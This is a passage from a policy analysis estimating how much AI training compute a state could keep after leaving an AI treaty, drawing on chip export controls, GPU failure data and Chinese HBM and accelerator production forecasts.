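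The closest current law to a cloud cutoff is an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) directs data centres and chip exporters to look for indirect ownership as well. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a local company with a Chinese parent would therefore count as Chinese. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

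These checks would help a coalition, which can't close a withdrawing state's accounts without knowing which ones they are. But the rule controls the supply of chips to data centres, whereas a treaty cutoff would also have to end the use of chips already installed. The licence requirement also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat. A customer could use the same chips to train a language model the next day, so the coalition would have to drop this exemption or monitor what customers run.

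The state's researchers would also lose hosted AI models, which run on the developer's computers and are now used by many programmers to write code. They could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI described DeepSeek and similar models as "not too far behind in quality". But the state would have to run them on its own chips, leaving fewer for training, especially if its engineers had depended heavily on American models.

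Drivers and firmware would cause fewer problems at first. Drivers are the programs a computer uses to control its accelerators, and firmware is software stored on the chips and circuit boards. The installed versions would normally keep working, because an ordinary accelerator can start without its maker's permission. The state would, however, have to replace programs that check a licence over the internet.

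The state would stop receiving software fixes from the chip vendor. Its engineers would have to work around bugs, close security holes and write low-level code for new kinds of models themselves. They also could not ask the vendor for help when thousands of chips kept failing to communicate, which would matter most for clusters the state had just built or seized. Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, would probably fall slowly.

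A state with its own chip designs avoids this dependence but may start with worse software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with Nvidia's. Chinese developers have therefore preferred Western chips when they could get them. After a cutoff, Huawei's engineers could keep improving their software, but nobody outside Nvidia could fully replace Nvidia's engineers.

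### Location checks and licences built into chips

A coalition could reduce the withdrawing state's fleet much further if the chips limited who could use them. One proposal is location verification. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. A reply within one thousandth of a second, for example, means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away.

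*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers increasingly favour location checks on chips as a way to catch smugglers. These checks would make the count of chips on a state's territory more accurate before an exit, but they would do little afterwards, because the state could disconnect its chips from the internet. The coalition would know where the chips had been but could not stop the state from training AI on them.

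Chips that need regular licence renewals, as in the design by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would have a much larger effect. If each licence lasted 30 days, the state would have at most 30 days of normal use after the coalition stopped renewing licences. But the state's engineers would have the chips in their own laboratories and could try to defeat the lock, so a coalition should not assume that every chip would stay locked through a two-year contest.

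Neither measure protects the coalition today. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, and that December it described optional monitoring software that can report a chip's location. Tang reported that in November 2026 a requirement for the US Commerce Department to track AI chips was still a proposal in the Senate. An estimate made now should therefore subtract nothing for remote disabling. A treaty might require built-in licences, but they would cover only new chips unless engineers found a way to add them to the millions already in use.

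### Moving chips from users to training

The last step is to estimate how many of the remaining chips can be used to train new models. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025 and the other half to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The research and training share was higher in 2024, when most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. Companies like OpenAI could therefore switch a lot of computing power from serving users to training.

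A government has more to draw on than the chips of its leading AI companies. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
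| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million H100e, well under half of the roughly 16 million that were probably running worldwide. Much of the rest is used to serve cloud customers or to select advertisements and videos for users. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and that Meta was dividing its chips roughly equally between advanced AI and recommender systems in mid-2025.

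A government that left the treaty could order these companies to hand over capacity, but it would not get all of it. Banks, hospitals and the armed forces rely on cloud services, and some of the chips are old or slowly connected to one another. If the state keeps a fifth of its fleet for essential services and another fifth for experiments, 60 percent remains, which is the share used in the example of the imaginary importer. A less determined government, or one facing angry voters, might get only half that share.

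### From chips to FLOP

With the number of training chips settled, the first section's formula gives the size of the run. It no longer needs a term for the share of the fleet, because the fifth step has taken care of that:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time = training FLOP

An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, the figure used in the first section, and about 2 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers, the figure Epoch AI uses to define H100e. A useful speed of 4 × 10^14 is therefore 40 percent of the 16-bit peak or 20 percent of the 8-bit peak. Using 40 percent of the 8-bit peak would double the estimate. That might be right for a skilled team, since major AI companies now widely train with 8-bit numbers, but 4 × 10^14 is a safer assumption for a state that has just lost its suppliers' support.

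At that speed, 100,000 H100e perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so they would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. In 90 days they would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the true number of chips were a third lower or 50% higher, which is Epoch AI's usual margin of error, the 90-day total would be between about 2 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The hypothetical importer with 240,000 training chips would reach about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time, or half that if its seizure of foreign data centres failed.

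### Why it matters how many chips are in one place

The formula treats all the chips as one machine. In a large training run, the chips must constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections. Companies can split a run between data centres, but the slower links between sites usually lower utilisation and take time to set up. So two states with the same number of chips could differ a lot in the largest model they could train in the first few months.

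Cottier and Bye (2026), for example, used satellite images to count the cooling units on the buildings of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). The units' size and type showed how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Cottier and Bye excluded one of the site's three zones because it had too little cooling for AI servers. They then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips probably filled the other two, assuming four months between sale and use.

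Cottier and Bye estimate that the site is running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. By Huawei's own figures, a 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The interval is wide because nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips. Only two of the other large Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed this total.

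SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Horinger holds about 4 percent of a Chinese stock of 2 million H100e and had used about 11 percent of all the 910C chips sold. The table shows how many operations each could perform in 90 days, assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100e. That rate may be too high for Huawei's chips.

| Fleet | H100e | FLOP in 90 days |
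|---|---:|---:|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| All of China's chips, if they worked as one machine | about 2 million | 6.2 × 10^27 |

China's total compute is nominally almost twice that of Colossus 2. If China could train only at one site like Horinger, its largest run would be about one-fourteenth the size of one at Colossus 2. If it could link several sites, its largest run would fall somewhere between those two levels.

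Scattered chips are still useful because most experiments need far fewer chips than a final training run, and a model can serve users from many small sites. The state could reserve its largest sites for training and move everything else to the small ones, so it would lose less from a scattered fleet than the table suggests.

The state could also move its chips into one place, but it would need a building with enough power and cooling. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of the outer shell to nearly full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Even the fastest frontier data centre took about four months. A state planning to train AI quickly after leaving the treaty would do better to build the data centres first, so treaty inspectors should be suspicious of large data centres with powerful cooling and few chips.

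## Estimating how fast the chips wear out

Some of the chips the withdrawing state has at the cutoff will break, and it will be unable to buy replacements. The effect depends on the share that fail permanently each year. Published figures range from under 1 percent to 9 percent, and a widely repeated claim is that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. Much of the disagreement arises because people count different events.

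The stockpile shrinks only when chips fail permanently and must be replaced. A training run may also stop because a program crashed or a chip hit a memory error, but the operator can restart it on the same chip. These restarts waste time, which lowers the fleet's average speed. A chip may also become obsolete, meaning that it still works well but costs too much to run compared with a newer model. Obsolescence matters mainly to owners who can buy something better.

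### How 419 interruptions became 9 percent a year

The most quoted data come from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of those stops were unplanned. Meta traced 148 of the unplanned stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

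Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, converted these counts into an annual failure rate of about 9 percent. The figure comes from adding the two kinds of GPU fault, dividing by the number of chips and scaling 54 days up to a year:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09

This rate counts interruptions, so a chip that fails, restarts and fails again counts twice, and a chip that recovers completely still counts as lost. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an estimate made for data centres in orbit, where nobody can swap a broken chip, notes that only three of the stops needed significant manual work. That suggests most of the chips recovered, but Meta's software could instead have moved the job to a spare server and left the broken one for a technician.

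Failure records from other clusters show that such counts can be misleading. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which had 17 failures in 55 days. Shilov's method would give an annual failure rate of 22 percent. But ten of the 17 failures came with error codes for which Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 99 failures during one stage of training a recent AI model, and software resolved 89 of them without human help.

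Multiplying the 9 percent by the share of failures that a restart cannot fix would not give a reliable estimate, because that share varies too much between studies. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites one study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures, and another on 256 GPUs, in which it fixed 73 percent.

### Counting the chips that technicians replaced

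Replacement records are better evidence. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 146 days of data on 608 H100s and 895 days on 448 A100s, the previous generation, from Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois. The H100s' weak point was their memory. When a row of memory cells goes bad, the chip replaces it with one of up to 512 spare rows. This replacement failed eight times among the H100s, a rate of 3.3 percent a year for that fault alone.

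Those eight events may not all have been permanent failures, because a reset can clear the error. The operators replaced only two H100s, or 0.8 percent a year, and four A100s, or 0.4 percent a year. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* counts all eight as permanent, which is one reason its central estimate of 4 percent a year looks high for young chips.

The Delta figures may be too low for a sprint. Only two H100s were replaced, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent. The H100s were also busy only 41 percent of the time, and a state in a hurry would work its chips much harder. Meta replaced GPUs about three times as fast in one of its A100 clusters as in another, probably because the workloads differed. Tripling Delta's 0.8 percent to allow for a similar difference gives 2.4 percent.

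A 146-day study is also too short to show how often chips fail when they are old. The best record of that comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs until 2019. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that for the first two years or so, a failure stopped a job only about once a week. Failures began to rise in July 2015. At the worst point, Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. At that rate, 23 percent of the machine would fail in a year.

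The cause was a manufacturing fault on the circuit board, which heat and age made worse. The processor was sound, but technicians could not easily repair the board and had to replace the whole module. Nvidia had stopped making the module by then. Oak Ridge still obtained about 9,500 replacements, some of them apparently made specially for it, but a state that had left the treaty could not count on getting any.

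*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counted 4,220 failures of the two main types among 19,319 Titan GPUs installed before 2016. Failures peaked when the GPUs were around three and a half years old. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) analysed over 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. Dividing the failures by that operating time gives an average failure rate of roughly 4 percent a year. This probably understates how fast the chips wore out, because Oak Ridge removed thousands of suspect GPUs before they failed.

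Blue Waters, another supercomputer with the same GPU, did far better than Titan. Bode, King and colleagues report in *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability* that it replaced 123 of its 4,228 GPUs in more than eight years, less than 3 percent in total, although most of its GPUs came from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's. Temperature may explain part of the difference. GPUs near the top of Titan's cabinets, where the air was warmer, failed sooner, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a recent reanalysis, finds the same pattern.

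Blue Waters also shows how easily operators mistake a temporary fault for a dead part. Its ordinary processors had 1,525 recorded faults, but only 140 turned out to be real failures. For the first few years, technicians replaced every suspect processor immediately. A state that can't buy replacements would have to test each suspect processor before replacing it.

### From an annual rate to a surviving fleet

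If a fraction f of the chips fails permanently each year, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)^t. At 9 percent a year, for example, the share left after three years is 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91, or about 75 percent. (Shilov multiplied 9 percent by three and got a loss of 27 percent, which is slightly too high because a dead chip can't fail again.)

| Permanent failures a year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
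|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 percent (H100s replaced on Delta) | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 3.3 percent (row-remapping failures on Delta) | 97% | 90% | 85% |
| 9 percent (GPU interruptions at Meta) | 91% | 75% | 62% |

For the first three years, 1 to 3 percent seems a reasonable range, with 9 percent as a pessimistic case. After that, the formula becomes less reliable because it assumes a constant failure rate. Titan's GPUs lasted well for more than two years and then began failing in large numbers, so no single value of f fits both periods.

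### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

Shilov's article is also the usual source for the claim that data-centre GPUs survive one to two years under heavy use, and three at most. It relies on a social media post by an anonymous investor, who quoted an unnamed person described as a principal architect at Google's parent company. Shilov could not verify the person's identity, but thought the claim had merit because modern GPUs give off 700 watts or more. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the quotation to what was probably a paid interview for investors. Experts in such interviews have a reason to sound certain, and this one gave an impression without providing failure records.

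The claim also fits badly with the data. If only a tenth of GPUs survived three years, 54 percent of those still working would fail each year, six times the rate Shilov derived from Meta's run. On Delta, technicians replaced fewer than 1 percent of the A100s in almost two and a half years. Those chips were busy 51 percent of the time, not far below the 60 to 70 percent in the claim. Goedecke reads the Titan survival curves as showing that over 95 percent of GPUs in the coolest third of each cabinet lasted three years.

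Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. These statements are weaker evidence than Delta's records because they don't include how many chips failed.

Three years may be a fair estimate of how long a well-funded company would find a GPU worth running. By Goedecke's figures, Nvidia's B100 uses about twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work, so a company short of electricity might scrap A100s that still function. A withdrawing state that could not get B100s would keep its A100s running.

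### Spares, salvage and cooler chips

Operators already keep spare machines to cover for those under repair. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for the 60 in use, and Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job on Delta would need 5 percent extra capacity to stay available 99.9 percent of the time. After a cutoff, the spares would also have to replace machines that fail permanently. A 5 percent reserve would cover permanent losses of 1 percent a year for about five years, but losses of 9 percent a year for only six or seven months. The state would have to set this reserve aside from its existing fleet, giving up 5 percent of its computing power from the start.

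A state could get parts more cheaply by stripping dead servers. Suppose it has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each. In one year, 50 servers break because a part other than a GPU fails, with ten failures each of power supplies, network cards, fans, drives and CPUs. Another 40 servers each lose one GPU. Without repairs, these 90 servers could not join a training run that needs complete machines.

Technicians could instead strip ten of the 50, two from each group. That yields eight good parts of every type, exactly enough to repair the remaining 40 servers. It also yields 80 working GPUs, half of which can replace the dead ones. The state ends up with 990 complete servers and 40 spare GPUs.

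Salvage works less well if most machines fail in the same way, as on Titan, because the stripped servers contain the same faulty part. It also can't save a GPU whose memory has died, since the memory and the processor share one package. Blue Waters relied on salvage after its maker stopped stocking parts. The maker delivered complete racks retired by other customers, and Bode and colleagues expected these to last for several more years. A state planning to leave the treaty could collect old servers in the same way.

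Unreliable chips can still do useful work. After the replacements on Titan, about half the GPUs were still of the failure-prone kind. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 nodes would run for 11 hours between failures using only those GPUs, and for 57 hours using only the replacements. They changed the scheduling so that large jobs tended to get the better GPUs. A withdrawing state could similarly keep its worst chips for serving users and running small experiments. Removing a few bad machines may also help a lot, since three of the 63 servers in Lablup's cluster accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

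Running chips cooler would probably make them last longer, but they would run more slowly. Suppose a state lowers the power limit, loses 10 percent of its speed and cuts permanent failures from 9 to 3 percent a year. The cooler fleet would be faster after about 20 months, but it would take almost three and a half years to catch up in total work done. A state that expects to win or lose within two years should therefore run its chips at full power, and it would gain even less from running them cooler if its failure rate was already low.

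### Other parts that could fail first

A working GPU is useless for training if its server has no power or network connection. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If those rates are the share of servers that fail each month, and none are repaired, 22 to 46 percent of servers would be out of use after a year, though most of their GPUs might still work. In the first year or two, a state could lose more computing power from a shortage of minor parts than from failed GPUs.

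Network parts are a common worry because large clusters have so many, but measured links have rarely failed. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057 percent of links between servers and switches failed each month at Alibaba, which would mean about 700 repairs a year for 100,000 links. A state could store enough cards and cables for that before leaving, and the MIRI draft's rules on sales do not mention them. *MCCL* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, based on an assumption that each link lasts five years on average. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would then have its first link failure within half an hour and need about 20,000 link repairs a year.

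The switch chips that connect GPUs directly to one another would be harder to replace. The Beam report attributes most faults in those connections to failed Nvidia switch chips. Newer systems use these chips to connect a whole rack of GPUs, so one failure can idle many working GPUs. A state without spares would have to take switch chips from another rack or run the GPUs with slower connections.

Cooling, power and storage caused manageable trouble on Blue Waters:

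- **Cooling:** Ten of the large fans that cooled its 288 cabinets failed in eight years, and each failure shut a cabinet down almost at once. Pump gaskets also wore out and leaked refrigerant, until technicians replaced them all.
- **Power:** Faults in the building's electricity supply caused 15 outages of the whole system, ten of them because of the weather.
- **Storage:** Technicians replaced about ten of the 17,712 disk drives a month, or 0.7 percent a year. When the original 2-terabyte drives were no longer on sale, they used 8-terabyte ones.

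Most countries with an engineering industry could make or adapt gaskets, fans and transformers, though liquid-cooled AI racks need more specialised parts.

Good maintenance can also increase the number of working chips. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of newly introduced accelerators in which the share available for work rose from 86.3 percent in the first month to 98.3 percent in the last, as engineers learned to detect and isolate faults. That is equivalent to adding 14 percent more chips. A state running unfamiliar hardware, such as seized servers or its own new chips, might therefore have more working accelerators after a year than it had at the start.

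### Wear compared with the loss of growth

Wear has little effect on a training effort that lasts one year. Even if 9 percent of the chips fail each year, the fleet does only about 5 percent less work in the first year than it would if nothing broke, 13 percent less over three years, and 20 percent less over five. These losses are all smaller than the usual error in estimates of the number of chips, which can be off by a third in either direction.

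Losing the supply of new chips is far more serious than wear. If a fleet grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of worldwide AI chip sales, every 100 chips would become 250 after one year and about 1,560 after three. Wear would have to destroy 60 percent of the fleet in a year to set the state back as much as missing one year of that growth. Growth will probably slow, and a treaty might hold the coalition's own fleet constant. But growth would have to fall to about 10 percent a year before wear at the pessimistic rate set the state back as much as the missed growth.

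Lack of growth therefore limits the state more than wear does over one or three years, and probably over five, unless the state can make its own replacement chips. Wear is hardest to predict in the fourth and fifth years. If the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, two-thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of the year, so a hidden defect like Titan's might not have shown up yet. H100s bought in 2023 would be about eight years old at the end of a five-year cutoff, and nobody has run H100s for that long. A five-year estimate should include a case in which half the fleet fails after the third year.

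## Estimating how many accelerators and memory chips can be made at home

A state that makes its own accelerators can replace the ones that fail during a cutoff, and perhaps enlarge its fleet. Its scarcest part sets the pace. Each accelerator needs one or more processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), several stacks of HBM and a slot on a packaging line. A surplus of one part can't make up for a shortage of another, so a year's output is:

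A = y × min(D ÷ d, H ÷ h, K)

D is the number of working dies the state makes in a year, and d is the number in each accelerator. H is the number of working HBM stacks it makes in a year, and h is the number in each accelerator. K is the number of accelerators that the packaging lines can assemble, and y is the share that still work after assembly.

Suppose a state can make 2 million good dies and 1.2 million good HBM stacks a year. Each accelerator uses two dies and four stacks, and 80 percent of accelerators survive packaging.

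| Part | Yearly supply | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Processor dies | 2,000,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1,200,000 | 4 | 300,000 |
| Packaging slots | 600,000 | 1 | 600,000 |

Memory limits production, so the state makes 0.8 × 300,000 = 240,000 accelerators. Having 50 percent more memory would add 120,000 accelerators, but doubling the supply of dies would not increase output. An estimate based only on the processor factory would be 800,000 accelerators.

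The supply figures must include only working parts, and yield (the share that work) varies a lot. Large dies fail more often because they are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, the yield of an 800-square-millimetre die would be 0.7^(800 ÷ 137), or 12 percent. Taller memory stacks also fail more often, since one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each of eight layers has a 95 percent chance of being sound and properly joined, 66 percent of the stacks work. At 89 percent per layer, 39 percent do.

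### Huawei's output, with and without foreign parts

China is the best-documented case, because American export controls have already cut off part of its supply. Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that China makes itself. In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, while Nvidia would ship 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would total about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the favourable end of the uncertainty range, Huawei's total would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

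Many of those 1.5 million chips contain foreign parts whose supply would end in a cutoff. The table groups the chips by the source of their memory. Its last column counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of the 880,000 to the older 910C.

| Chip | Made in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
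| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Only the 950PR and the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM could stay in production under a complete cutoff. Together they come to about 500,000 H100e, a little over half the total, and just 120,000 of that has high-bandwidth memory. The 910C depends on foreigners for its processor too, as a teardown found dies from Taiwan's TSMC. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry. (Even an all-Chinese chip comes from a factory full of foreign machines, which is a separate weakness.)

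The 910C's memory comes mostly from a stockpile that was large in January 2025 but due to run out within two years. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each in late 2024, shortly before American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei and that a fifth of chips fail in packaging. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Allowing for failures, those chips used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 350,000 910C packages, of which 280,000 would work. Memory smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000 910Cs in the table.

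### How the 1 percent forecast works

Epoch AI also estimated that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year.

The calculation starts from the number of silicon wafers that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, sets aside for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The research firm SemiAnalysis puts that number at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Because these are year-end rates and production is growing, the average for each year is lower. It also takes about five months to turn a new wafer into a finished accelerator. Adjusting for the gradual increase and the delay cuts the estimate for 2026 by three quarters.

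Huawei then gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. A smaller firm, XMC, makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. The model converts this memory into chips using the product mix on Huawei's published roadmap, after allowing for yield. It calculates Nvidia's output in a similar way, with Nvidia taking 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in each of the next two years.

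High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck at first. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the gap in total computing power is nearly 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11-fold, but Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte grows to nine times Huawei's, so the total gap is still about 100-fold.

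Huawei's processors improve slowly because SMIC cannot buy the best lithography machines. SMIC's densest mass-production process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking two layers of processor, but does not plan to do this in an Ascend chip until 2030.

SMIC nevertheless seems able to make enough processor dies for the memory available. Huawei's 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with two of about 665 in the 910C, probably to raise the yield. Under the phone-chip assumption above, yield would rise from 18 to 35 percent. A standard wafer holds roughly 140 of the smaller dies, so about 50 would work. All the 950s in the table would then need roughly 4,500 wafers a month from SMIC, much less than the 30,000 a month that CXMT is due to use for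 HBM. SMIC could probably make more, since it also makes tens of millions of phone chips for Huawei. If packaging or processors turned out to be scarcer than memory, Epoch AI's figures would be upper limits.

The comparison with Nvidia is less useful for a treaty than for trade policy, because a coalition that had paused its own AI development would care more about what the withdrawing state could train than about its market share. A million H100e would equal 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Working together for 90 days at the useful speed assumed earlier, they could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP of training, some 3,000 times the MIRI draft's ceiling.

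### Has China started making HBM in volume?

The forecasts depend on a product that CXMT has only just begun to make. The generation of HBM that matters here is HBM3E, which followed HBM2E and HBM3. South Korea's SK Hynix started mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, according to The Investor, and it and Samsung have since moved on to HBM4.

*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found on 25 November 2026 that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. Reports that CXMT had started mass production appeared ten days later. They trace back to a 5 December research note by Morgan Stanley's semiconductor analysts for Greater China. *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, quotes the sentence from the note that dates the start to November and puts the yield at about 40 percent. *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (快科技, 2026) reports the same note, so the two articles count as one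 piece of evidence. Neither quotes CXMT confirming the claim.

Other reporting makes it credible that production has started but casts doubt on the volume. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had already described small-scale production. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published on 28 October, reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. A line that started in November would have shipped very little by the 25th, so Downing and Morgan Stanley may both be right.

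The yield is less certain. Reuters' two anonymous sources put it at 20 to 30 percent in October, and in early December the Japanese bank Nomura estimated about 25 percent after final testing, as 林 reports. These figures need not conflict with Morgan Stanley's if it measured yield at an earlier step. If they do conflict, the difference is large, because the same wafers give 60 percent more memory at a 40 percent yield than at 25 percent. Completion of CXMT's Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM has also been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

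According to the reports, CXMT can make HBM3E and customers have samples, but large-scale supply is still a forecast. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

Huawei ships memory under its own brands, which makes domestic production harder to count. Tom's Hardware names two types, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, and Downing notes that Huawei has not said who makes its HBM. If CXMT does, adding Huawei's memory to CXMT's would count the same stacks twice. Huawei will present a custom HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027. 李 (2026), in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*, explains that the conference accepts only designs tested in real silicon. However, a laboratory could meet that requirement with a handful of working samples.

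Because of this late start, the number of 950DTs made with Chinese HBM in 2026 is probably lower than the 240,000 that Epoch AI expected, unless Huawei had another Chinese source earlier in the year. Packaging happens about two months before shipment, so memory that CXMT made in November would mostly go into chips shipped in 2027. A delay of a few months would affect the 2028 forecast much less.

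### What China could add during a cutoff

林 reports that Morgan Stanley expects China to make enough HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 accelerators, which would leave more than 80 percent of the AI chips shipped in China that year without it. If each of the 800,000 matched a 950DT, together they would add about 400,000 H100e. China had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. A fleet of that size would lose 60,000 H100e a year at a 3 percent failure rate, or 180,000 at the pessimistic rate of 9 percent. China could therefore replace its losses and still expand its fleet by roughly 10 to 20 percent a year, whereas the world's chip sales were growing 2.5-fold before the cutoff.

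Three adjustments would raise that estimate:

- **Other Chinese designers.** Huawei's output is smaller than the country's. In Epoch AI's model, firms such as Cambricon and Alibaba get almost a quarter of Chinese HBM in 2026 and about a third in 2028. If they used it as well as Huawei does, China could make nearly 1.5 million H100e from its own HBM in 2028, where Huawei alone would make 1 million.
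- **Slower memory.** Huawei could keep making the 950PR, which uses something close to the low-power memory in phones. CXMT produces a great deal of that. Another 750,000 of these chips would add about 380,000 H100e a year, at least on paper.
- **Government orders.** CXMT can process about 350,000 wafers a month, by Nomura's estimate, and gives only about 9 percent of them to HBM. A government in a sprint could order it to give 30 percent. That would be 105,000 wafers a month, slightly more than SemiAnalysis expects at the end of 2028, at the cost of a severe shortage of memory for phones and ordinary computers.

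The last of these could matter most, and commercial forecasts leave it out. Its speed would depend on how quickly CXMT could stack the extra wafers. HBM needs copper connections running vertically through holes in each layer, and American export controls cover the machines that fill those holes with metal and some of the machines that etch them, so CXMT couldn't simply reassign its existing lines. An estimate for a two-year sprint might reasonably assume that a mobilised China reaches its planned 2028 output a year early, but not much more.

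Estimates for 2030 are much less certain. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China's HBM wafer production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, up to nine times China's whole stock at the end of 2025. The scenario requires four years of rapid factory building, which a cutoff of chipmaking machines is meant to prevent.

### Training on Chinese chips

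DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia hardware, according to Epoch AI.

Much of the trouble is Huawei's immature software, CANN. Large training runs strain it more than almost any other job does. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new system, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But Nvidia's 72 chips can all communicate at full speed at once. In Huawei's system, messages between distant chips pass through shared links that may be congested, so performance depends on how well programmers keep communication between nearby chips.

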